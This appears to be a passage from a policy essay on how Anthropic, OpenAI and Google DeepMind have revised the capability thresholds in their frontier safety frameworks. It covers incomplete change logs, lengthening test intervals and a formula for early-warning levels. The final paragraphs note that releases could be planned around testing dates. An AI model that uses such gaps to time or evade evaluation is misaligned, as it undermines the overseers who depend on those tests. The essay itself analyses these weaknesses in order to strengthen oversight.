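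Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again in April and July 2026. The July version no longer uses the 2018–2024 baseline. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and AI must plausibly account for much of the increase. This is harder to meet than a comparison with an average, but the baseline can't rise as AI speeds up research, because it excludes progress that AI helped to produce. Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold, so it clearly didn't keep moving the threshold to avoid ever reaching it. However, reaching it triggers security projects, closer monitoring and external review, not a pause.

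OpenAI attributed its 2025 revision to the need for tests that could keep up with more frequent releases and to what it had learned since 2023. Its change log listed twelve items, including the marginal-risk clause, but omitted the change to external access and a new footnote on models adapted from earlier ones. Under the footnote, if the earlier model was below the High level, an adapted version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. This avoids pointless testing, but each adaptation in a series could seem insignificant even if together they increased capabilities significantly. OpenAI promised another rewrite after Astra.

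When Google DeepMind removed the figure of "2x" from its threshold for AI research, it said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new wording is less precise, and "historical rates" can include progress that gets faster every year. Deleting "can" may matter even more. Under the earlier wording, a model could reach the threshold by being able to speed up research. Now it must already have done so, which makes the threshold depend on effects rather than capability. Google DeepMind has argued that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That may justify weaker safeguards in some cases, but it doesn't explain a vaguer definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's scores for how it defines thresholds and acceptable risk. But the next version of the framework, 3.1, strengthened ten existing commitments and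 weakened six, by Zhu's count.

Readers often can't see these changes unless they compare the documents themselves. Zhu found that developers' own accounts didn't clearly identify 64% of significant changes, and didn't mention 30% at all. California requires a justification for a significant revision, and the EU's code of practice requires a change log, but a company can satisfy either with general remarks. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change and its direction. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its recent revisions, but not of the 2026 rewrite, its largest.

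### Stopping the drift

A fixed baseline and a cumulative total would prevent the drift in the ten-release example only if the company acts on the total. By the tenth release, its managers could argue that holding back one more model would avoid only 3 of 30 points. Schelling's defender is in the same position and can always judge the latest step too small to fight over. The company therefore has to decide in advance what it will do at a given total, and someone other than the managers of the next release should hold it to that decision.

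Early-warning levels, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, give a company time to prepare. How far below the line an alert should be depends on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long it needs to build safeguards:

Alert level = line − monthly progress × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)

Suppose the line is at 30 points, models gain 1.5 points a month, the company tests every six months, and safeguards take four months to build. The alert level should be 15 points. If progress doubles to 3 points a month, the alert level falls to zero, which means the company should start building safeguards immediately. Testing every three months would raise the alert level to 9 points.

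The rate of progress is hard to predict. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish that margin, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. A company that can't measure its margin should make it larger, even though some safeguards will then be ready before they are needed.

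Retesting at set intervals catches improvements that come from better tools and methods after a model's release. But the intervals can also lengthen. In 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If AI progress then doubled in speed, four times as much progress would occur between tests as before. A better rule would require a test after a set amount of time or a set increase in capability, whichever came first. Anthropic once had such a trigger, a fourfold increase in effective computing power, but dropped it in the 2026 rewrite.

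Frameworks also need a safeguard against companies revising a rule just before it applies. Companies could judge each model by the version of the framework in force when its training began, and let only stricter changes apply immediately. Exceptions for rules that prove harmful or unworkable would be reasonable if an outside body had to approve them. Outside evaluators could run some tests without notice so that a company couldn't plan its releases around the testing dates.
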